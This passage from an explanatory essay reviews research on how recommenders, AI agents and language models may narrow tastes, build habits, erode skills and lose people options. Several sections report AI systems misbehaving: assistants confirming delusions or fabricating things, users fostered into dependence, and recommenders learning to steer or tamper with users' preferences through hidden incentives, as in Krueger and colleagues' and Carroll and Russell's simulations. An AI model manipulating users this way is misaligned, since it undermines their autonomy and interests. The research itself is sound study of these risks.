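Their first study used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers repeatedly drew two pages that the user already followed and asked GPT-4o, a language model, to choose one. The model acted either as a generic agent, which received no information about the user, or as a personalised agent, which was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a short profile based on their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

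Both agents favoured the more popular page. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. For a woman who likes crime dramas, a personalised agent can pick an obscure one, which keeps her choices different from her neighbours'. But it may then pick nine more crime dramas, which would narrow the range of what she watches.

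Both agents could pick only from pages the user had already chosen to follow. People can therefore come to look more alike merely because a system selects from what they already like. Mara's agent could stay within her existing tastes and still send her to the series every evening, if a liking for series was the taste she shared with most people.

In the second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150 items, and Matz and colleagues compared their picks with those of agents. The generic agent's picks were again far less distinctive than people's own. The personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than people's own, so the small loss of distinctiveness in the Facebook study may not generalise. Compared with random picks from the catalogue, the personalised agent again narrowed the range of topics more than the generic one did.

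In the same study, participants saw the catalogue in random order, in an order chosen by a generic model, or in an order personalised to them, and their choices hardly differed. Chaney and colleagues' simulation assumed that rank strongly affects choice. In this experiment, though, people could browse all 150 items and had to choose at least ten, and they mostly found what they wanted wherever it was listed. A feed that plays the next video automatically is a different situation, but the contrast with the simulation suggests that the effect of a recommender's ranking depends a lot on how easily people can look past the top of the list.

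The table sets out what each study can say about the four changes.

| Study | Variety within a person | Difference between people | Concentration on a few products | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues, simulation | Not measured separately | Fell with retraining | Varied by algorithm | Fixed by assumption |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | Fell | One user only | One user only | Changed by assumption |
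| Aridor and colleagues, experiment | Distinct titles rose 1.2% | Not measured | Fell | Not measured |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 simulation | Fell over time | Fell on Amazon, changed little on Last.fm | Rose over time | Not measured |
| Matz and colleagues, agents' picks | Mostly fell | Fell with generic agents, mixed with personalised ones | Not measured | Not measured |

### Writing and ideas

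Language models could make what people produce more alike, as well as what they consume, because so many people ask the same few models for help. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers were given story ideas from a language model. The ideas helped individual writers, but the stories written with them were less diverse as a group.

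Later studies mostly agree, though the average effect is modest. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the increase at about a third of a standard deviation. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport.

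The average doesn't show how differently people use the models. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the AI polish their explanation of it. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of its group, so higher numbers mean less diversity.

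| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI polished explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike only when the AI supplied the ideas. Without AI, non-native speakers produced clearly more diverse metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when the ideas came from the AI. When the AI only polished the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as diverse as before, but the wording of the explanations became more alike. Raters also gave writers higher marks for creativity when the AI had supplied the ideas. Each writer therefore has a reason to use it this way, even though the group ends up with a narrower set of ideas.

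Programming shows a similar split between ideas and expression. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle had become more alike in its literal text, but found no evidence that contestants were converging on the same approaches. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a study of student essays, found that changing the instructions to a model could turn a homogenising effect into a diversifying one.

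AI use does not always make people's writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a random group of them to use AI. About 70% of that group did, and a detector flagged much more of the group's text as machine-written, but their essays were no more alike than the other students'. This may be because more of them asked the AI to explain concepts than to draft their answers, which would fit Dong and Yakura's finding that convergence comes from borrowed ideas.

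### After people stop using the system

Homogenisation amounts to lock-in only if people stay alike once the system is gone, and few studies have checked.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students who did creative tasks every day for a week. About half used ChatGPT on the five middle days. The two groups' answers were equally varied at the start. A month after the experiment, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users were no more creative than the others, but their answers were more alike (average similarity of 0.39, against 0.33). Dolan reports that the meta-analysis also found some carry-over to later tasks, but de Rooij and Biskjaer treat this as preliminary because it comes from few studies.

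Contractor and Reyes asked their students to write again a week later without AI. The difference in how much text the detector flagged had disappeared. The detector measures how machine-like the prose is, not how similar the students' writing is, so this result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. Five days of practice may also have a more lasting effect than a single 35-minute session.

Even if this similarity lasted, it would not be a similarity of taste. Students who have seen ChatGPT's answers may remember the sort of thing it suggests and use it when given three minutes to write about a sponge. They could do this without wanting anything new. The experiments on writing also covered ideas, designs, essays and code, but did not measure whether people's political or moral opinions converge.

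An experiment could show that a system had homogenised tastes by randomly assigning some people to use it for long enough to affect their tastes, then taking it away and offering everyone the same options. The former users would have to choose more alike than everyone else. None of the studies in this section did this for what people watch, buy or do with their evenings. The chatbot experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues measured preferences directly, but they tested whether people came to prefer an AI's company or advice, not whether people's preferences became more alike. There is reasonably good evidence that what people consume and write converges in some settings, but almost none that their tastes converge permanently.

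### When too few people want the class

Convergence can remove real options even if no one's taste has changed. Many goods have fixed costs. A teacher, for example, costs the same for three students as for thirty, so a class will run only if enough people sign up. The economist Joel Waldfogel calls such effects preference externalities, because what is available to one person depends on how many others want something similar.

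Suppose thirty people in Mara's town might attend the class, and each goes on a third of evenings, so ten turn up on average. Each pays 10 and the evening costs the school 60, so the school needs an average of six people to cover its costs. Some of the thirty then install the recommender and start going on only 2% of evenings, as Mara did. With twelve users, average attendance is 6.24 and the class survives, but a thirteenth lowers it to 5.93 and the school has to close the class.

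The other seventeen never used the recommender and want to attend as much as ever, but they lose the class too, so they have lost an option under any definition. The measures of power that did not register the change in Mara over the year now fall as well. If the class was the only way into the course abroad, her chance of reaching it is zero under every policy.

The school responds to attendance, so it would close the class even if the thirteen still liked languages as much as ever and stayed at home because the next episode had started. People can therefore lose options even if their tastes stay fixed, as they do in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Chaney and colleagues suggest that shifts in consumption may eventually change what companies produce, since firms such as Netflix and Amazon use viewing data to decide what to make, but they did not simulate this.

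The same mechanism can also add options. A film that appeals to one person in ten thousand has no audience in a small town, but it has a large one worldwide if something brings it to those people's attention. Aridor and colleagues conclude that as recommenders improve, platforms have more to gain from investing in moderately popular titles. They also cite 2023 work by Mary Benner and Waldfogel showing that medium-budget films have remained commercially sustainable in the streaming era. Better recommendations may well be giving people more choice in film and television.

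Unlike a streaming service, Mara's class can only draw on people who live nearby. Online catalogues could therefore become more varied while the evening classes, clubs and small venues that compete with them for people's time lose the attendance they need. A study of concentration inside one streaming service would not detect this. The studies of recommenders, agents and language models also don't trace the whole process from a system's suggestions to the closure of something that people had stopped using, so how often this happens is unknown.

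A closure like this is also harder to reverse than a change in one person's habits. If Mara deleted the recommender before the class closed, she could go back on her own. After it closed, at least six people a night would have to want it again at the same time, and the school would have no attendance figures showing that they did.

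## Habits and tastes never discovered

After Mara deletes the recommender, two things could keep her away from the class even if it is still running. Her habit of watching series may persist, or she may never have found out that she would enjoy the class. These problems need different remedies, because a few weeks away from the screen might weaken the habit but wouldn't help her discover that she would enjoy the class.

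### A stock that use builds up

Economists often treat a habit as a stock that grows with use and wears away with disuse. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call this stock consumption capital and describe it with the equation

dS/dt = c − δS

Here S is the stock, c is how much the person consumes now, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. In their sense, someone is potentially addicted to a thing if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. The definition covers heroin and cigarettes as well as television, music, religion and jogging. Consumption capital can make a person's life worse or better, so a habit isn't harmful in itself.

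Becker and Murphy also hold that a person's underlying preferences stay the same. On their account, Mara has one fixed utility function, in which her enjoyment of tonight's episode depends on how much she has already watched, and the year only increased that amount. Others would say that her tastes changed.

Most habits fade once their cause is gone. To see when one locks in instead, let h stand for the strength of Mara's viewing habit, from 0 to 1. Her chance of watching a series on a given evening depends on h, and each evening h moves a tenth of the way towards that chance:

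Chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−8(h − 0.5)))

New h = h + 0.1 × (chance − h)

The numbers in this illustrative model don't come from measurements of real viewers. If h starts at exactly 0.5, her chance is 50% and h stays there. If h starts anywhere else, it drifts until it settles near 0.02 or 0.98.

Suppose that h is 0.45, so the habit is fading. Mara then catches a cold and spends two evenings on the sofa, where she is certain to watch, and this raises h to about 0.55. The habit keeps growing after she recovers. If the 8 in the formula were a 3, habit would influence her choices less, and the same two evenings would make no lasting difference.

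| Number in the formula | Starting h | Chance of watching at first | After thirty evenings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.55 | 60% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 54% | 52% | 50% |

The difference comes from the effect of a little extra habit near the middle. With 8, raising h by 0.01 raises her chance of watching by about 0.02, which more than replaces what wears off. With 3, which is below the dividing line of 4, the same increase raises her chance by less than 0.01, so the extra habit shrinks.

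Lock-in of this kind can be easier to undo than it looks. If h has reached 0.98 and something keeps Mara from watching for six evenings, h falls to 0.52 and the habit grows back. After a seventh evening, h falls to 0.47 and the habit fades by itself. A week's holiday would therefore break the habit, but nothing in her ordinary routine would. Luck plays no part because h depends on her probability of watching, not on whether she actually watches. If h depended on her actual choices, she might break the habit by chance, but she would skip the series seven evenings in a row only about once in two million tries.

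Becker and Murphy derive the same pattern for people who plan ahead. When past use raises the appeal of present use strongly enough, consumption falls to nothing if it starts below a tipping point and climbs to a high, stable level if it starts above. They think this explains why people tend to smoke either a good deal or not at all. A temporary event can also cause a permanent addiction, as when a soldier starts taking drugs under the stress of the war in Vietnam. But they acknowledge that most veterans who were addicted there stopped after coming home. So even with hard drugs, many people end up in the bottom half of the table.

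### After the payments stopped

The best evidence on habit in digital media comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

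While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 in the three weeks after that. The effect of the payments therefore outlasted them, as the idea of a habit stock predicts, but it was shrinking. By the researchers' estimates, the difference falls by a little over a third every three weeks, which would take it below one minute a day about half a year after the last payment.

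The result looks like the version of Mara's habit with a 3 in the formula. However, Allcott and colleagues used a linear demand model, which has only one level at which use can settle, so it could not have shown lock-in even if some participants had experienced it. An average of 12 minutes might mean that everybody was slowly drifting back, or that one person in ten had given up two hours a day for good and the rest had already returned to normal. Distinguishing these cases would require a longer study that followed individuals.

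Some of the persistence may also come from the apps rather than their users, because a feed has different data about someone after three weeks of lighter use. Luo and colleagues, who studied the clips urging people to go to bed, traced a similar after-effect to retraining.

A second, independent random assignment gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the final three weeks. Access to the tool cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People would probably not pay to restrict themselves unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

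Allcott and colleagues combined the two treatments in their model and estimated that 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems, meaning it was beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. About half of this came directly from temptation. The other half came from habit, because giving in today makes tomorrow's use more appealing. The habit estimate depends more heavily on the model, which also predicted that the time limits would become more effective over time as people's habits wore off, when in fact their effect weakened slightly.

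The experiment also tested whether people plan around their habits, as Becker and Murphy assume. Participants learned about the payments three weeks before they began. Someone who planned ahead would have cut down during the wait, especially towards the end, to make the paid weeks easier. The group cut its use by about 5 minutes a day, but mostly in the first half of the wait. In the second half the cut was only about 2 minutes a day, compared with the 16 that the model predicts for a fully forward-looking person. Yet participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect on their use, so they knew about the habit but did little to plan for it.

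This makes a person's ability to foresee a change a less reliable way to tell a welcome change from a loss than it seemed. Mara might be able to predict exactly how her evenings will change and press play anyway. A limit she could set in advance would help someone like her more than a warning about the habit.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, stress that people differ widely. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and for more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the platforms, and that no participants were under 18. They distinguish engaging features, which people would gladly let themselves use more in future, from addictive ones, which people would rather not have if they could choose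 beforehand. Both increase the time people spend on a platform, so time alone can't show which kind it has built. The question now matters legally, because in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms.

These results don't isolate the effect of an AI system. The six apps included web browsers, and the payments rewarded people for using the apps less, whether or not a recommender had prompted the use. The paid group didn't spend the time they saved on other phone apps, but the experiment gives little idea of what they did instead, and whether anyone joined a class is unknown.

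### Learning what one likes

A habit can keep Mara at home even if she knows that she would enjoy the class more. The second mechanism works even on someone with no habits at all, because it depends on what her evenings can teach her. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. A provider, such as a streaming platform, decides which goods she gets and in what combinations. After each experience she notices how much she enjoyed it overall, and she works out the value of each good from the whole record. With two goods, her enjoyment is

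u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

The x's are the amounts of each good, the β's are what a unit of each is really worth to her, α is a baseline she knows, and ε is random noise with variance σ². Her best guesses at the β's are the ones an ordinary regression would give.

Suppose Mara only watches series with her flatmate, and only sees her flatmate when they watch series. These evenings are worth 8 more to her than the baseline. The series might be worth 8 and the company nothing, or the reverse, or each might be worth 4. All three possibilities fit her experience, and a thousand more such evenings would not distinguish between them. The two columns of data in the regression are identical, so only the sum of their β's can be estimated. If her flatmate moved out, Mara would not know whether to go on watching.

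Della Lena and colleagues set this extreme case aside in their main results by assuming that the consumer has had enough variety to form some estimate of every good. But they show that a milder form of the problem persists. Say Mara has watched a series alone once and spent one evening with her flatmate without watching it. She can now roughly estimate how much more one is worth than the other, with a variance of 2σ². After a hundred more evenings watching the series with her flatmate, she would know almost exactly what the two are worth together, because the variance of that estimate would fall from 2σ² to about 0.01σ². But the variance of her estimate of the difference would still be 2σ². One further evening alone with the series would then cut it to 1.33σ².

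The hundred evenings are an example of what Della Lena and colleagues call popularity-biased bundles, which give the consumer more of the things she has most often had together. They prove that, for a provider who knows nothing about her true tastes or her mistakes, repeating this pattern is the most effective way to slow her learning. "Popular" in the proof means frequent in her own past. They connect the result to recommenders that favour what is popular with everyone, but the two kinds of popularity coincide only for someone whose history already resembles everyone else's.

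A provider who knows a consumer's mistakes can stop her learning altogether, at least on average. In one of the paper's examples, two goods are each worth 1, but the consumer thinks the first is worth 0.9 and the second 1.2. If the provider gives her two units of the first and one of the second, she expects a total value of 3 (1.8 plus 1.2) and gets 3 (2 plus 1). Because her two mistakes cancel out, she has no reason to correct either, and she may hold both indefinitely.

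At the other extreme, she learns fastest if she has each good alone and equally often, which is how Mara spent her evenings before the recommender. If someone spends thirty evenings on each activity, the errors in her three estimates have a total variance of 0.1σ². If she instead watches a series on 81 evenings, reads on 7 and goes to the class on 2, which is about what Mara's later habits would produce, the total is 0.66σ². That is more than six times as high, and three quarters of it comes from uncertainty about the class. She spends most of her evenings on the series, the one activity she hardly needed to learn more about.

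Varied evenings also help her learn what she likes, a benefit that the entropy of her choices didn't measure. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, even a person who picks at random benefits, because she can stop doing so once she finds out what she likes. The benefit is largest early on and shrinks as her estimates of her own tastes improve, so a later narrowing harms her less if she has had time to learn first.

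Providers sometimes gain by introducing people to goods they have neglected. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Office, which introduced spreadsheets to many people who had bought it for the word processor. They model a monopolist that knows a consumer's tastes and cares enough about future profits. The firm teaches her about a neglected good if, once she knew its worth, that good would earn more than her current favourite earns now. Otherwise it protects the favourite. A recommender's operator might therefore want Mara to discover documentaries, which it can also sell her, but it would have no such reason to want her to discover a class at the local school.

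The theorems describe an idealised consumer who remembers every experience, draws the right statistical conclusions and takes whatever the provider offers. A real person remembers less but can also look elsewhere, and might learn a lot about the class from a friend without going. The theorems do show that a system can leave someone's true tastes unchanged, remove none of her options, and still prevent her from ever wanting what she would most enjoy. She would keep believing that the class isn't for her because she has no evidence otherwise.

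The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. If Mara spends a week away from the screen reading and her habit weakens, she comes home free to try the class but knows no more about it. If she goes once and learns that she loves it, she may still return to the sofa the next evening because her habit is strong.

### Skills that fade

Skills fade with disuse, as habits do, and losing a skill can leave a person unable to do something even if she wants to. Suppose Mara once spoke enough French to follow a course in Lyon but has since relied on a translation app for every conversation in French. If she tried to take the course now, she might fail, and however much she wanted to take it, she would need time to relearn the language.

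The best-known field evidence that AI assistance has this effect is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. It compared how experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it to help find growths. The share of these unassisted procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the detection rate, and that only nineteen doctors took part. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews this evidence, counts it as one contested observational study.

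Experiments give clearer evidence over much shorter periods. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people answered reading-comprehension questions with or without AI help, and then everyone worked alone. The people who had received help solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% in the control group, and they skipped more. They were still able to read well enough to solve the problems, but had probably become less willing to make the effort.

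*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) adds that people ask for more help when they have to give up less to get it. In its experiment with logic puzzles, participants who had asked for help did worse once help was no longer available. Asking may have kept them from practising, or the people who found the puzzles hardest may have been the ones who asked.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show lock-in. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how it might happen. Skill erodes with disuse until, past some threshold, working unaided becomes so unpleasant that people avoid it. In the final stage, which the paper calls preference inversion, people no longer experience their dependence as a weakness and prefer to have the assistant do the work. If that is right, losing a skill can lead to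 an induced preference shift. The theory is untested, and its main obstacle is that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, an old finding that the paper accepts. Mara's French would probably come back within a few months of practice, which is soon enough for next year's course but too late if enrolment closes on Friday.

Whether such losses matter also depends on whether the tool remains available. A driver who can no longer read a map can still reach every town she could before, as long as her phone works.

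### Asking an assistant what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why it doesn't count loss of skill as disempowerment in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation is no worse at getting where she wants to go. The paper's concept of situational disempowerment concerns whether a person's beliefs are accurate, whether her value judgements are really her own, and whether her actions fit her values. A lost skill counts only if she needed it for one of these, as she probably does with the ability to work out what she thinks of a friend's behaviour.

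Sharma and colleagues' definition suits their purpose, which was to judge single conversations, but it leaves out part of what matters in Mara's case. If she doesn't care about French today, she can lose it without being disempowered by their definition, since her beliefs, judgements and actions may all be in order. She would still have lost a way to reach a future she might have come to want. Their definition covers whether people act on the values they have, while practical reachability also covers people whose values would have developed.

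A team including Sharma and McCain, who work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the company's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Their data are the largest body of evidence on how people hand decisions to an AI assistant. One language model first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. No researcher read the conversations without permission. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

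Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were much more frequent when people talked about their private lives:

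| Subject of the conversation | Share with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Software accounted for around 40% of all conversations, which kept the overall rates low.

The cases most like habits are those in which users let the assistant decide what they said or did. Some people asked it what to write to a romantic partner, sent its text with little or no change, and came back for the next message, dozens of times in one conversation. Others consulted it about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Sharma and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning sign rather than as disempowerment in itself, and found that distortion was more likely when users were dependent. An adviser with its own aims might even encourage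 such dependence to gain influence later.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. In 0.018%, about one in 5,600, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it. Their regrets included "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant. The method also could not detect people whose values had shifted along with their judgements, because they would have nothing to regret.

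The study also couldn't track users across conversations. It can show that a user asked for a script forty times in an evening, but not whether she asked more often in March than in January, or whether she could still write the message herself. Without that information, it can't establish a growing habit or a fading skill. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It is unclear whether the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

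In those ratings, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval dropped below average only when they had acted and regretted it. The team then tested a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's answers during training, on prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

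## Whether optimisation rewards making people predictable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that training a recommender to maximise clicks rewards it for changing what people want. In a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he thinks a social media algorithm trained this way would get more clicks by altering what people like "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them what they already like. More predictable people would click on more of what the feed offers them. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

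If Russell is right, Mara's evenings may have narrowed because narrowing them paid. His claim combines four premises:

1. Predictable users bring in more clicks.
2. Recommendations can make people more predictable.
3. Training can find the recommendations that do this.
4. Changing people in this way pays better than learning to predict them as they are.

### When predictability pays

Predictability benefits the operator only if it means reliable clicking, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but earns the operator nothing. Suppose the feed has room for one suggestion each evening, and Mara clicks on it only if it matches what she is in the mood for. Suggesting the series every time gets a click on 33% of evenings at the start and 90% after the year. But if the feed has room for all three activities, she clicks every evening both at the start and after the year, so her new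 predictability earns the operator nothing. Real feeds have a few slots and millions of items to fill them with, so optimisation plausibly does reward making people predictable.

*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) offers some support for the idea that optimisation rewards making people predictable. Across several datasets, users who rarely chose niche items tended to be more predictable, and a recommender could in principle reach higher accuracy with them. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that steering one person towards popular items would make that person easier to predict. It also doesn't fit well with Russell's political example, because the more predictable users had mainstream tastes. He supports the example by remarking that it is hard to imagine what articles a die-hard centrist would reliably click on, but a centrist who loves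 football might click on every match report.

A company can also profit from people's predictability without any clicks, by selling predictions about them. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) cites a Facebook service that predicted customers' loyalty. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried that Facebook had a financial interest in making the predictions it had made come true. The paper examines how a company could do this, but does not set out to provide new evidence that any company does.

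### What recommendations can change

Experiments show that a feed can change people, but they rarely test whether it makes them more predictable. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), participants liked the posts that a personalised, engagement-based ranking promoted. They also formed more polarised and less accurate beliefs under it than under any other ranking tested. Polarised people may be easier to predict, but the experiment measured accuracy and consensus, not predictability.

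A laboratory study described in PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* offers closer evidence, though it did not involve people's tastes. Participants learned to sort imaginary aliens into groups, and for some of them a personalising algorithm chose what they saw. Those participants looked at a narrower range of features, as measured by entropy, and later made more sorting errors. Their attention became more predictable, partly because the algorithm had limited what they could look at.

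Predictions can also make people harder to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that forecasts a clear road, which then fills with drivers who have seen the forecast. Recommendations usually make people easier to predict. If a model predicts that someone will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. The prediction can therefore come true without any change in her tastes.

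### Incentives and side effects

A recommender can change people a great deal even if its training gives it no credit for doing so. Imagine one that forecasts the share of evenings on which Mara will watch a series and promotes series accordingly. A higher forecast leads her to watch more:

Share of evenings = 0.2 + 0.7 × forecast

She starts by watching on one third of evenings, and the operator retrains the recommender every month to match the latest data. The first forecast is 33%, which leads her to watch on 43% of evenings. The next forecast is therefore 43%, which raises her viewing to 50%. The month after, it rises to 55%. Her viewing and the forecast eventually settle at 67%, double her starting rate, although each version of the recommender only matches what she did the month before.

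Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model at such a point performatively stable, because it looks optimal on the data it has helped to create. They contrast it with the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error once people have reacted to it. The table compares the squared error of three forecasts, averaged over evenings.

| Forecast | Error on Mara's original habits | Share of evenings she then watches | Error after she has reacted |
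|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, the best fit to her original habits | 0.22 | 43% | 0.26 |
| 67%, where retraining settles | 0.33 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100%, the best after she reacts | 0.67 | 90% | 0.10 |

At the stable point Mara is exactly as hard to predict as she was at the start, since watching on two thirds of evenings is no more regular than watching on one third. Her change is a side effect. The 100% forecast is a terrible description of the original Mara, but it does best by producing a Mara whom it fits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's final error into two parts to capture this difference:

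Final error = error on current data + change in error caused by people's reaction

Reducing the first part is learning. Russell's claim is about reducing the second, which is steering. For the 100% forecast, the first part is 0.67 and the second is −0.57.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse such side effects mathematically. The recommender in their model treats users' tastes as fixed, but users are drawn towards whatever it recommends. It cannot plan to change their tastes, because it has no representation of tastes changing, but it changes them anyway. The more it relies on recommendations that already seem to work, instead of trying others, the more it can polarise users.

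A comment in *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, an online discussion of Russell's claim, suggests a way to tell whether a recommender shows extreme content because it makes people more predictable or for some other reason. The test is whether training would still select a recommender that showed as much of it if extreme content did not have that effect. The commenter guesses that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. In that case, predictability would not explain the feed, even if people did become more predictable as a result.

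Mara loses the same future options whether or not the system is rewarded for steering her, but the difference affects which remedies would work. Removing a reward for steering would do nothing about the monthly retraining in the example, which never included such a reward.

### The hidden-incentive experiments of 2020

Krueger and colleagues published the first tests of whether training leads a system to act on an incentive to change its own future data. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score. A present incentive is *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A system that behaves that way *pursues* the incentive. A recommender that learns only from the next click has a hidden incentive to change its users, because making them easier to predict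 later does not raise the score it learns from now.

The researchers built two small tests. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so the best forecast that doesn't influence them is zero for both. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one stops the other from varying at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. In the other, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should never cooperate, so cooperation is a sign that training has revealed the longer-term incentive.

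Programs trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side. At regular intervals, the method overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often failed, even though the scoring rule had not changed. Each program still learned short-sightedly, but the method tended to copy programs that were already benefiting from their earlier actions.

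Programs failed even when the method compared them after every step instead of after several. The researchers' explanation is that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high scores. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is, failed in three of five runs for a similar reason, even though it doesn't use a population of programs.

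The proposed fix, context swapping, moves the programs between copies of the environment, so a program that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next program there. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the ordinary level, but with ten programs and selection at every step, the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news site. There, putting a type of article in the top slot always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article appealed to them. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up as a single type of reader. Selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were over 60% accurate, while less accurate ones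 caused less drift than under ordinary training. Readers changed under every method because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation, so it shows only that selection can speed up the change.

Real operators also choose between versions of a model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, point out that a firm can account for people's reactions by making this choice with A/B tests, which try different versions on random groups of users. If a test runs long enough for tastes to change, it may favour the version that changed them, even if every version was trained only on the next click. A test that lasts a few days would miss slow changes.

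Systems that plan ahead don't need this extra layer of selection. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an experiment by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with the preferences of simulated users. The users became more polarised when shown opposing political views, as people had in an earlier field study. Sparr's own simulation directly rewarded recommenders for moving users' opinions, but it was meant to show what might become possible rather than what platforms do now.

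### A simulation with a reward for predictability

The fullest demonstration of Russell's mechanism is a 2022 study by Carroll, Russell and colleagues. It represents each simulated user's preferences, and each item of content, as a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each step, the recommender offers a mix of content and the user picks an item, usually one close to her own direction.

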